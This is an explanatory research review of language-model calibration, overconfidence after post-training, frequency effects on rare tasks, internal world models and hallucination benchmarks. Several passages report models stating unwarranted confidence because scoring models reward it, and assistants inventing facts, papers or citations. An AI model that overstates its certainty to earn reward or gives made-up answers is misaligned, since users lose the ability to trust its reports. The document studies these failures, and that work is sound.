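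These figures are for ArmoRM, a scoring model based on Llama 3. An assistant trained on its scores would score higher by claiming high confidence, whatever its answer. Tulu 2, a model trained by direct preference optimisation, showed the same bias more weakly, preferring the confident copy about 60% of the time.

It is less clear whether this bias makes calibration worse. Leng and colleagues report that it does, and on a set of common-sense questions, models stated high confidence much more uniformly after preference training. But across their full results, which cover two models, two ways of prompting and six sets of questions, standard reinforcement learning raised the calibration error of stated confidence in 11 of the 24 cases and lowered it in 13. In some of these cases, accuracy rose towards the model's already high stated confidence. On school mathematics with reasoning, for instance,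 one model's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its calibration error fell from 44 to 26 points.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, propose a different cause, which they call preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, a model that matched them would split its probability between the two replies 70 to 30, but preference training tends to push the preferred reply well past 70%. Xiao and colleagues argue that this effect carries over to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not it is right. Four preference-trained models had calibration errors between 14.2 and 20.1 points on such questions. The researchers picked these models for their poor calibration, and passed over the official Llama 3.1 8B model partly because its calibration was decent, so the four are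 not a fair sample. The experiments also don't separate preference collapse from other possible causes of overconfidence.

### Rewards for correct answers

Rewarding correct answers might seem a better way to get honest confidence than rewarding popular ones. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared it with supervised training on the same 500 questions. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, their smallest model changed as follows:

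| Version of Qwen3 1.7B | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 67.5% | 29.9 points |
| After supervised training on answers | 68.6% | 7.4 points |
| After reinforcement learning with a checker | 73.7% | 24.4 points |

Reinforcement learning improved accuracy more but left the model badly overconfident. The same trade-off appeared with larger models and, in nearly every case, on other tasks, including judging whether a prompt was safe.

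To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues looked at the answer token, which states the final answer after a passage of reasoning. In at least 94% of sampled replies from the starting models, this token had a probability above 99%, whether the answer was right or wrong. When they replaced the reasoning in a reply with reasoning from another question that had led to a different option, the model switched to that option 92% to 100% of the time, again with near certainty. The answer token therefore only copies the reasoning's conclusion, and its probability measures how clearly the reasoning names an answer. Doubt about the answer could still appear as disagreement between separate attempts, but not in the answer token's probability in a single attempt.

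The experiment doesn't show that checked rewards destroy good calibration. The starting models were already very overconfident, and their names suggest they were Qwen's released assistants, which had already been through post-training. The two methods also differ in more than the reward, since the supervised models answered immediately and the others reasoned first.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

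Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that overconfidence also comes from presenting an answer as the assistant's own. They presented each of the four options for an MMLU question once as the assistant's reply and once inside the user's message, then asked the assistant how likely the answer was to be correct. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the assistant's reply, by 16 points when they used P(True), by 18 points when the assistant gave a percentage, and by 27 points when it chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high".

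Only one of the four options can be right, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the totals averaged about 198% to 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's turn. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making the model more confident in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right.

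The assistants had not chosen these answers themselves, because the researchers inserted every option in turn, including ones a model would never have picked. The wording also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer", which might account for part of the gap. But the effect also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions with no listed options. It also appeared in GPT-5.2, a commercial OpenAI model, whose confidence in its "own" answers was 8 to 22 points higher. The finding suggests a simple precaution when asking for an assistant's opinion of an answer, which is to paste the answer into a new message as if it came from somewhere else.

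### Comparing three signals of confidence

The experiments measure confidence mainly from token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, and the model's stated certainty. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured all three on the same assistants. For agreement they used semantic entropy, which groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, and if they split evenly between two meanings, it is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The table averages calibration error over five sets of questions and three assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

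| Signal | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| Average token probability | 37.0 points |
| P(True) | 37.0 points |
| Semantic entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 35.7 points |
| Stated percentage | 28.7 points |

Stated confidence is better calibrated, but all four calibration errors are very large. The comparison also puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage, because it isn't a probability and has to be converted into one to compute a calibration error. The conversion doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which answers to check, because that requires only discrimination between correct and incorrect answers.

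Tan and colleagues also followed the open model OLMo 2 through three stages of post-training, using trivia questions.

| Signal | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After rewards from a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 16.3 | 19.6 | 21.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 25.8 | 19.7 | 19.1 |
| Stated confidence | 30.0 | 22.7 | 20.5 |

Token probability got worse at each stage, while the other two signals improved, so whether post-training harms calibration depends on which signal one measures. Stated confidence may improve because the question asks for a number in a particular form, and later training makes a model better at following such instructions.

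A model's stated confidence can have a modest calibration error and still be nearly useless for choosing which answers to check. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the experiments by Leng and colleagues, discrimination after standard reinforcement learning ranged from 0.49 to 0.68. This is partly because models rarely state low confidence. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) tested five models on 10,000 reasoning problems, and the models mostly stated confidence above 90% even though their accuracy varied widely.

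Agreement among repeated answers therefore seems to hold up best after post-training, at least for telling good answers from bad. The 20-model comparison in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* also suggests this. Post-training can still make agreement less reliable, as the overconfident assistants in the tests by Nakkiran and colleagues show. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that a model repeats every time, and measuring it takes many times as much computing as producing a single answer.

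Models may be getting better at stating their confidence as they learn to reason, as *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon et al., 2025) reports. A model that has written out several approaches to a problem has more to base a confidence percentage on than one that answers at once. The percentage can draw on all of the reasoning, including false starts, whereas the probability of the final token reflects only the conclusion.

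### Restoring calibration

Several groups have reduced models' overconfidence, mostly without losing much accuracy. Each row below shows how much a method changed results from its own starting point. The rows can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different tests and measures of confidence.

| Repair | Model and test | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model scores the assistant's reply (Tan and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, trivia | 17.3 → 3.1 | Unchanged |
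| More supervised training (Xiao and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B, exam questions | 19.5 → 2.4 | 62.3% → 64.1% |
| Changed loss on the answer token (Yaldiz and colleagues) | Qwen3 1.7B, common sense | 24.4 → 16.0 | 73.7% → 73.7% |
| Reward adjusted for stated confidence (Leng and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B, common sense | 17.3 → 4.6 | 76.4% → 77.0% |

Tan and colleagues leave the assistant unchanged and estimate confidence by feeding its reply to its base model and averaging the probabilities the base model gives to the tokens. Across all their tests, this cut the average calibration error from 37.0 to 16.4 points. The method worked very well on trivia but much less well on SQuAD, another set of factual questions, where errors of 21 to 32 points remained. One likely reason is that an average over tokens isn't the probability that an answer is right. In "The capital of France is Paris", most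 of the words are easy to predict, so the average can be high even if the base model gives "Paris" a low probability.

A version of the method that takes less compute avoids running the whole base model. It learns a linear map from the assistant's last layer to the base model's last layer, then uses the base model's final step to compute probabilities. This reduced the average error to 18.6 points, and the map worked about as well on sets of questions it had not been trained on. If such a simple map can recover the base model's confidence, post-training probably leaves much of the information about uncertainty in the network and changes how the network uses it.

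To repair calibration, Xiao and colleagues went back to the cross-entropy loss and trained their four preference-trained models on 3,000 exam questions with the correct answers. Calibration errors fell to between 2.4 and 6.5 points, and they also fell on science questions from a different source. When they also trained the models to predict the text of the questions, one model's accuracy rose to 83%, but its calibration error was 9.0 points instead of 2.4. A model they trained only to reduce calibration error had almost none, but it ended up guessing at random, with 25% accuracy.

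Yaldiz and colleagues change reinforcement learning itself, so that it pushes the final token's probabilities towards certainty when the answer is right and towards an even split between the options when the answer is wrong. This removed about a third of the smallest model's calibration error on common-sense questions, but like the supervised repair, the method needs known correct answers.

Leng and colleagues do without a key by letting the scoring model's opinion stand in for correctness. If $r$ is a reply's score without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is the recent average score, and $s$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the new reward is

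$$r + 2\,(r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

At 90% stated confidence, a reply that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 points, and one that scores 1 point below average loses 0.8. High confidence now raises the reward only when the scoring model rates the reply highly, so a persuasive error would still be rewarded for certainty. In the common-sense test, the method cut calibration error by nearly three quarters but left discrimination at 0.58. The model had learned to state lower confidence in general but had not learned to identify its mistakes. A version for direct preference optimisation did better with another model on school mathematics with reasoning, reducing calibration error from 42 to 19 points and raising discrimination from 0.53 to 0.72.

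Where an answer key exists, the reward can compare stated confidence with what actually happened. Damani and colleagues pursue this idea in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which trains models to reason about their uncertainty. A simple reward of this kind gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence $q$ and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

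$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

This is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70%, but 0.40 if it states 100%. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The incentive is sound, but Turtel and colleagues found with forecasts that models trained on sound incentives can still differ in calibration.

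### From open models to commercial assistants

Most of these measurements come from models with 72 billion parameters or fewer, and the more detailed studies of causes and fixes mostly used models with 7 or 8 billion. Researchers use open models because they need the base model, the token probabilities and sometimes the network's internal values, which companies seldom release for their strongest systems. Experiments on open models can show that a mechanism exists. For example, if a scoring model gives higher scores to confident replies, any developer who trains on human preferences has reason to check for the same bias.

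The effect went in the same direction in the two commercial cases above, GPT-4's loss of calibration and GPT-5.2's greater confidence in its own answers. Its size is much harder to predict for other models, because it varied roughly fifteenfold among six open models that went through broadly similar training. Current commercial assistants also rely more on long reasoning, and Tan and colleagues did not test their repair on reasoning models. An outsider cannot apply the repair to a closed assistant without access to its base model, but can ask the assistant questions with known answers, repeat each one several times, and compare its accuracy with both its stated confidence and how often its answers agree.

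## Tests of what models have learned from text

An assistant's confidence doesn't show whether it worked out an answer or relied on similar text from its training. Researchers try to find out in two ways. They compare accuracy on tasks that require the same work but differ in how common the task or its answer is in ordinary text, or they look inside the network for the facts the answer should depend on.

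### The same task with likely and unlikely answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here" becomes "Fgnl urer". Counting back 13 places decodes any message, but in *Embers of Autoregression* (autoregression here means next-token prediction), McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would do better when the decoded message was likely English. They took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with odd ones to make less likely sentences, then shuffled the words in those sentences to make very unlikely ones. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

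Bayes' rule explains why this might happen:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the answer is as text. A model's estimate of the fit is imprecise, so the second factor can affect its answer. If the model decoded perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every answer but one, and the second would make no difference. In one test, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about people's names being "chanted" for security reasons, and wrote "changed" instead. Suppose the model estimated that "chanted" fit the coded letters 5 times as well as "changed", but that "changed" was 50 times as likely in that sentence. The combined odds would then be 10 to 1 in favour of "changed". Across a set of sentences with one odd word each,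 GPT-4 produced the more natural sentence more often than the correct one. With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, it once answered with the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

Errors of this kind are hard for a reader to catch, because the wrong answer looks more sensible than the right one.

Counting gave similar results. In one example, GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly, but it also answered 30 when there were 29. People write 30 much more often than 29. In the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), most of the five models counted lists of words most accurately when the total was a common number, often a multiple of ten. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the number was than with how large it was (absolute correlations of 0.84 and 0.70).

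How common the task was also mattered. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on pairs of tasks that need nearly the same steps.

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3: 76% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32: 33% | (7/5)x + 31: 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |

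The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the second has no particular use. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, so explanations of ciphers often use it too. GPT-4 did fairly well only with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common on the web. It scored below 3% with each of the other 22.

The main difficulty with tests of frequency is that a rare task may also be harder. Most people would find it harder to sort words in reverse alphabetical order, so McCoy and colleagues also had the models sort numbers. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted 82% of the number lists correctly in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing the order was not itself the problem. GPT-4 also spelled 99.9% of a thousand words correctly, so the division of text into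 tokens probably did not prevent it from identifying letters. The frequencies are estimates from a public collection of web pages, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training text.

### Newer models on rare tasks

GPT-4 had to answer these questions immediately. OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, reports that o1 decoded 92% of the messages with the likeliest answers and 47% of those with the least likely. Most of the gap between common and rare tasks had disappeared, however. o1 formed acronyms correctly 100% of the time from first letters and 99.9% of the time from second letters, although it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. Some of the gap returned on harder tasks. For example, when every word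 in a list began with the letter i, o1 was again better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested newer models, from 2024 and early 2025, on ciphers with all 25 shifts. With a short, simple instruction, GPT-4o got 80% right, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, got 98%. The rare shifts that GPT-4 had failed on were therefore no longer a serious problem. But the messages were single seven-letter words, all of them likely, so the test doesn't show whether o3-mini would also read "chanted" as "changed".

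Plausibility still seemed to influence models' answers in 2025. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on questions about sentences with nested clauses that described either plausible or implausible events. On easy questions at a middling level of complexity, Claude without reasoning got 84% right for plausible sentences and 67% for implausible ones. At a much higher level of complexity, reasoning raised its accuracy by 14 points for plausible sentences and 49 for implausible ones, as one would expect if reasoning led Claude to follow the grammar instead of relying on plausibility. But Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on plausible sentences, so reasoning doesn't reliably remove the bias.

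Programming offers a harder test of how models handle rare tasks. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave models 80 short problems to solve in Python and in five deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck, for example, has eight commands, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. GitHub lists about 685,000 projects for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck and 125 for Whitespace. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model solved more than 11% in any of the other five languages, even with the manual in the prompt and up to five rounds of feedback from running the code.

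Three months later, models did far better with working tools. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested four of the languages and let models edit files and run programs without limit. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems on average, including all 80 in Whitespace, where it had solved none in the earlier test. In Brainfuck, the strongest models mostly wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this, GPT-5.4 dropped from 79 solved problems to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27.

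So a model can use a common skill to do a rare task if it can check its work. How common a task is therefore tells us little about how accurate a system with tools will be, although it may still be a fair guide to the accuracy of an answer that the model writes without checking. The results also show that a rarer language is not necessarily harder for a model. Brainfuck is by far the most common of the four languages, but the smaller GPT-5.4 mini solved only 6% of the problems in it, compared with 89% in Whitespace.

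### How often a fact appears

A stranger's birthday cannot be worked out by careful reasoning. In the cipher and list tasks, the probability of the input usually made little difference, but McCoy and colleagues found that it had a large effect on all five models in a birthday task.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used models with public training text to measure how accuracy on a question varies with the number of relevant training documents. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand.

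Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues compared the models with people. People did best on the questions linked to the fewest training documents, but they had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the comparison rules out little except that the questions were confusing. In a stronger test, the researchers chose trivia questions at each level of frequency, deleted all the documents their method linked to those questions, and trained a new model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had once had many documents. It barely changed on the rare ones, which the original model had mostly got wrong anyway. Both models answered the same questions, so the questions' difficulty can't explain the fall.

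The count of documents is rough. When the researchers read a sample, only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, so a fact with ten "relevant" documents may have had only three or four that could answer it. From the trend in BLOOM models of different sizes, they estimated that a model might need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. That estimate assumes that developers change only the size of the model, but they have changed much else since 2022.

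Giving a model a document to read works better than making the model larger, but it doesn't completely remove the effect of how often the answer appears in the training text. *NanoKnow* (2026) studied nanochat, a small open model, and found that when it answered from memory, it was more than twice as accurate on frequent answers as on rare ones. With the evidence in the prompt, accuracy still tended to rise with frequency. A chatbot that has found the right web page may therefore be somewhat more likely to misreport an obscure name than a famous one.

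*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes controlled training runs in which models went through a phase of comparing things by how often text mentions them, instead of by the property in question. If asked whether France or Kazakhstan has the larger area, a model in this phase would tend to choose France because people write about it more, although Kazakhstan is several times larger. This shortcut probably gets many pairs right, because people also write a lot about large countries, so a model could get a decent score on such questions while still relying on it.

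In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns tested the link between the singleton rate and false statements by training simple word-pair models on lists of facts about films and controlling how often facts appeared. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose from almost nothing to about half. That share stayed below the singleton rate, which the theorem allows because miscalibration also rose.

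The theorem also implies that a model could make fewer false statements if it were worse calibrated. Miao and Kearns tested this by training T5-Small, an older type of transformer, on invented biographies with a singleton rate of 28%. Late in training, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times. False statements fell by about 40%, presumably because the model became more likely to state the facts it had seen most often and less likely to attempt those it had barely learned.

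I would not expect a similar gain in a chatbot. Late repetition made false statements more common in GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. The improvement also appeared in text that the model wrote freely, where it could write mostly about familiar people. If the model has just become more likely to do that, the change does not help a person who asks about someone obscure. On direct questions, T5-Small's accuracy barely changed, while ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly.

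### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It has 817 questions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, as one would expect if predicting human text better includes predicting human mistakes better. The percentages don't measure how truthfully models answer ordinary questions, because the researchers discarded many candidate questions that GPT-3 had answered correctly.

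In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test, but the post-trained model was much better. The post-trained model still made at least one mistake that looks like an effect of frequency. Asked to name a guitarist called Elvis who was the son of an actor, it chose Presley instead of Perkins.

The questions and answers have been public for years, and developers may have trained on them, deliberately or not. A high score today is good evidence that a model won't repeat these particular myths, but much weaker evidence that it won't repeat misconceptions in specialised fields that no test covers.

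### A board game inside a network

Accuracy alone can't always show whether a model represents the facts or relies on a good shortcut, so some researchers examine the network itself. The best-known experiment uses Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer that learned only from lists of moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves, but it could in principle have done this by memorising sequences.

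To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers used probes. After each move, a layer of the network contains a list of numbers, $h$. The researchers know from the list of moves what the board looks like at that point, so they can train a small separate program to work out the state of a square from $h$, then test it on games it has not seen. The simplest sort, a linear probe, computes one score for each possible state $k$ and picks the highest:

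$$s_k = w_k \cdot h$$

Here $w_k$ is a list of weights that the probe learns. If the probe is right far more often than chance on new games, $h$ contains information about the board.

That doesn't mean the network uses the information. The moves determine the board completely, so a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the board from any good record of the moves. To test whether it does, the researchers changed $h$ until the probe's output was a slightly different board, for example with one disc turned over, and let the network continue from there. Its predictions changed to fit the altered board. This is much better evidence that the network uses the board than the probe's output alone, because the moves in the input had not changed.

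*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler description of the code. The network records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, and not as black, white or empty. This is an economical choice, since both players follow the same rules. It also makes the intervention easy. To turn over a disc, one can add a multiple of the difference between two directions:

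$$h' = h + \alpha\,(w_{\text{yours}} - w_{\text{mine}})$$

This kind of arithmetic controlled the network's moves accurately. A linear probe that looked for black and white would have missed much of the signal, so a failed probe is not good evidence that a network lacks the information.

It is harder to say how far the result extends to chatbots. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defines a "world model" strictly as a mapping that ideally preserves the structure of the world. In Othello, this would mean that updating the network's numbers after a move gives the same numbers as making the move on a real board and encoding the new position. The paper lists one set of 132,588 championship games and another of nearly 24 million synthetic ones, all describing the same small world with fixed rules. Web text describes a much larger world, and some of it is wrong. The experiment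 shows that predicting a sequence can lead a network to represent the world the sequence describes, but not that a network trained on web text will do so for a subject such as tax law.

### Accurate orbits and the wrong physics

Prediction can also succeed without the representation that a scientist would hope to find. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports on a model trained on the paths of planets. It predicted the paths accurately. The researchers then asked whether it had picked up Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between two bodies as

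$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

In one test, researchers gave a trained model a few examples of a new task and examined how it extrapolated. Many rules will fit a few examples, so the rule the model uses indicates what it learned before. A model that had organised its knowledge of orbits around Newton's law should quickly learn to predict forces. The tested model did not, and when the researchers searched for a formula that matched its force predictions, they found a nonsensical law.

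The model could do the task it was trained for without learning about forces, because a planet's orbit is a regular curve that can be continued without knowing what causes it, as astronomers did before Newton. In Othello, by contrast, the legal moves depend directly on the discs on the board, so predicting them is much harder for a network that doesn't track the discs.

Users risk assuming that a model that is reliable on one question is also reliable on a related one. Someone who had checked a hundred of the model's orbits would have good reason to trust the next orbit, but no reason to trust its predictions about the forces. The study also found that models that scored higher on this kind of test performed better after fine-tuning on new tasks that depended on the same underlying facts. Because the study used a model of orbits, it doesn't show whether a chatbot that was trained on physics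 textbooks and can write out Newton's law when asked also applies the law when it predicts an orbit.

### Planned rhymes and familiar names

Researchers know what to look for when a model deals with board games or planets, because the rules are known, but in ordinary conversation they have to discover which signals matter. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to do this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a partial copy of the model from components that mostly respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or a famous person, and traced which components activated which. They then tested their account by strengthening or suppressing the same signals in the original model.

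In one test, Claude completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote the first word of the second line, signals for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" signal, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a signal for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". Claude still produced one token at a time, but its choice of early words depended on the planned last word. This is direct evidence that a model that predicts the next token can plan ahead.

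In Claude, a signal for declining to answer was active by default when a user asked a question, and a familiar name activated other signals that suppressed it. Claude answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but said it didn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they switched on the "known name" signals for Batkin, Claude falsely claimed that he played chess.

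The same fault can occur without any interference. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. His name was probably familiar enough to suppress a refusal, even though Claude couldn't recall any of his papers. A model that relies on familiarity with a person, rather than knowledge of the particular fact requested, will be most prone to make up answers about people who are fairly well known, and more likely to decline when the person is completely unknown to it.

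These are case studies of a model that developers have since replaced several times. The researchers estimated that their method satisfactorily explained about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. The copy also leaves out part of what the original network does. The interventions make the main links credible, but they don't establish how often a misfiring signal causes a false answer in everyday use.

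Tan and colleagues used a linear map to recover much of a base model's confidence from an assistant's last layer, so other assistants probably contain useful signals of doubt too. Like a probe, though, the map doesn't show whether that information affects the assistant's decision to answer.

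## Benchmark results on different kinds of task

Users can see a model's answers but not the signals of doubt inside its network. In a benchmark, researchers put the same questions to many models and mark the answers. The strongest models of late 2026 do much better on some kinds of task than on others, but part of the difference comes from how researchers mark the answers. A "hallucination rate" can be a share of all answers or a share of the questions that a model failed to get right, and "I don't know" can count for a model, against it or not at all.

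### Facts recalled from memory

The company Artificial Analysis tests how much models can recall without searching the web. Its *AA-Omniscience* reports that a language model generated the original version's 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, came out in October 2026 and had results for the newest models by November.

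Besides accuracy, the test reports a net score and a hallucination rate for each model. The net score is accuracy minus the share of questions the model gets wrong, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, had both the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. It therefore gave a wrong answer to about 12% of the questions. Its hallucination rate by this definition is about 57%, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it failed to get right.

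Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its accuracy can't have been much above 65%, or its net score would have been among the top three. For this model, the table uses an assumed score of 600 correct answers out of 1,000 questions.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon, if it got 600 right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 790 | 600 |
| Wrong | 120 | 16 |
| Declined or partly answered | 90 | 384 |
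| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 57% | 4% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 12% | 1.6% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 13% | 2.6% |

When Fable didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 57% of the time instead of declining to answer. A reader deciding whether to trust an answer Fable has already given needs the last row of the table, which shows that 13% of its answers were wrong. Fable is still a worse choice than Gemini for someone who needs to avoid mistakes. By the table's figures, Gemini is better once the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 1.8 times the benefit of a right one.

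A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, had the third-lowest rate on the list, 8%, and a program that declined every question would score 0%.

These figures have improved quickly. At the test's launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a best accuracy of 57%, for GPT-5.5, and a lowest hallucination rate of 17%, for Grok 4.20. GPT-5.5 also admitted not knowing an answer less often than its rivals, according to the newsletter article *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, so a model that knows more isn't necessarily better at admitting when it doesn't know. The best accuracy rose from 57% to 79%, which probably understates the progress, because version 1.1 dropped questions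 that had become too easy and this lowered most models' scores.

### Long conversations and web search

Real conversations go on for several turns, and an early mistake can lead to later ones. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. A second language model played the user and wrote two follow-up questions for each. The models being tested had to cite a source for every factual claim, and an automated judge searched the web to check whether the evidence supported it. A true statement can therefore count against a model if its citation doesn't support it. The test doesn't count admitting ignorance as a hallucination.

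The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that the best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.5, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38.2% of cases with search. These results date from February 2026, and developers have since replaced both models, so current rates are probably lower. Although search halved Opus 4.5's rate, many unsupported claims about law and medicine remained, and their citations could make them look better founded than they were.

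The test's website, *HalluHard*, reports that models usually declined to answer when a question concerned something made up. They did worse on real but obscure things, filling in missing details with likely ones. This fits the experiment in which Claude declined to answer about the invented Michael Batkin but credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write. A user who sees an assistant decline a question about a nonsense name has therefore learned little about how it will handle a real but obscure subject, such as a minor court case.

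Search helps most with models that get little right from memory. Google DeepMind (2025) combined four tests of factual accuracy in its FACTS suite, with these results for three models of late 2025, as listed in Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*:

| Model | From memory | With web search | From a supplied document | About an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
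| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% |

When these models answer from memory, the best and worst are 46 points apart in accuracy, compared with 11 points when they use search. Each column uses its own questions, so comparing them gives only an approximate gain from search. The figures are also not hallucination rates, because accuracy doesn't separate wrong answers from declined ones. Claude scored 30.6% from memory, but it may have declined to answer many of the remaining questions. Gemini's average of 68.8% likewise doesn't mean that it gets facts wrong about a third of the time, although Hacks/Hackers interprets it that way.

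### Answers drawn from supplied documents

The scores in the third column are only 62% to 70%, even though the model is given the right document, partly because of how the test works. In the original version of the document test, described by Google DeepMind (2024), three language models judge each reply. They first disqualify it if it doesn't properly address the request, then check whether the document supports what it says. An accurate but unhelpful reply fails, and so would a needless "I can't tell from this document". The 31% of replies from Gemini 3 Pro that failed were therefore not all hallucinations.

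*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, updated August 2026) asks 204 questions about figures that are missing from a long document, so the correct answer is always that the figure isn't there. GPT-5.5 answered correctly 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so the comparison with the others may not be fair. Most of these models rarely invent a missing figure. But a model that always replied "not in the document" would also score 100% and be useless for reading documents, so these results need to be read alongside a test that penalizes such replies.

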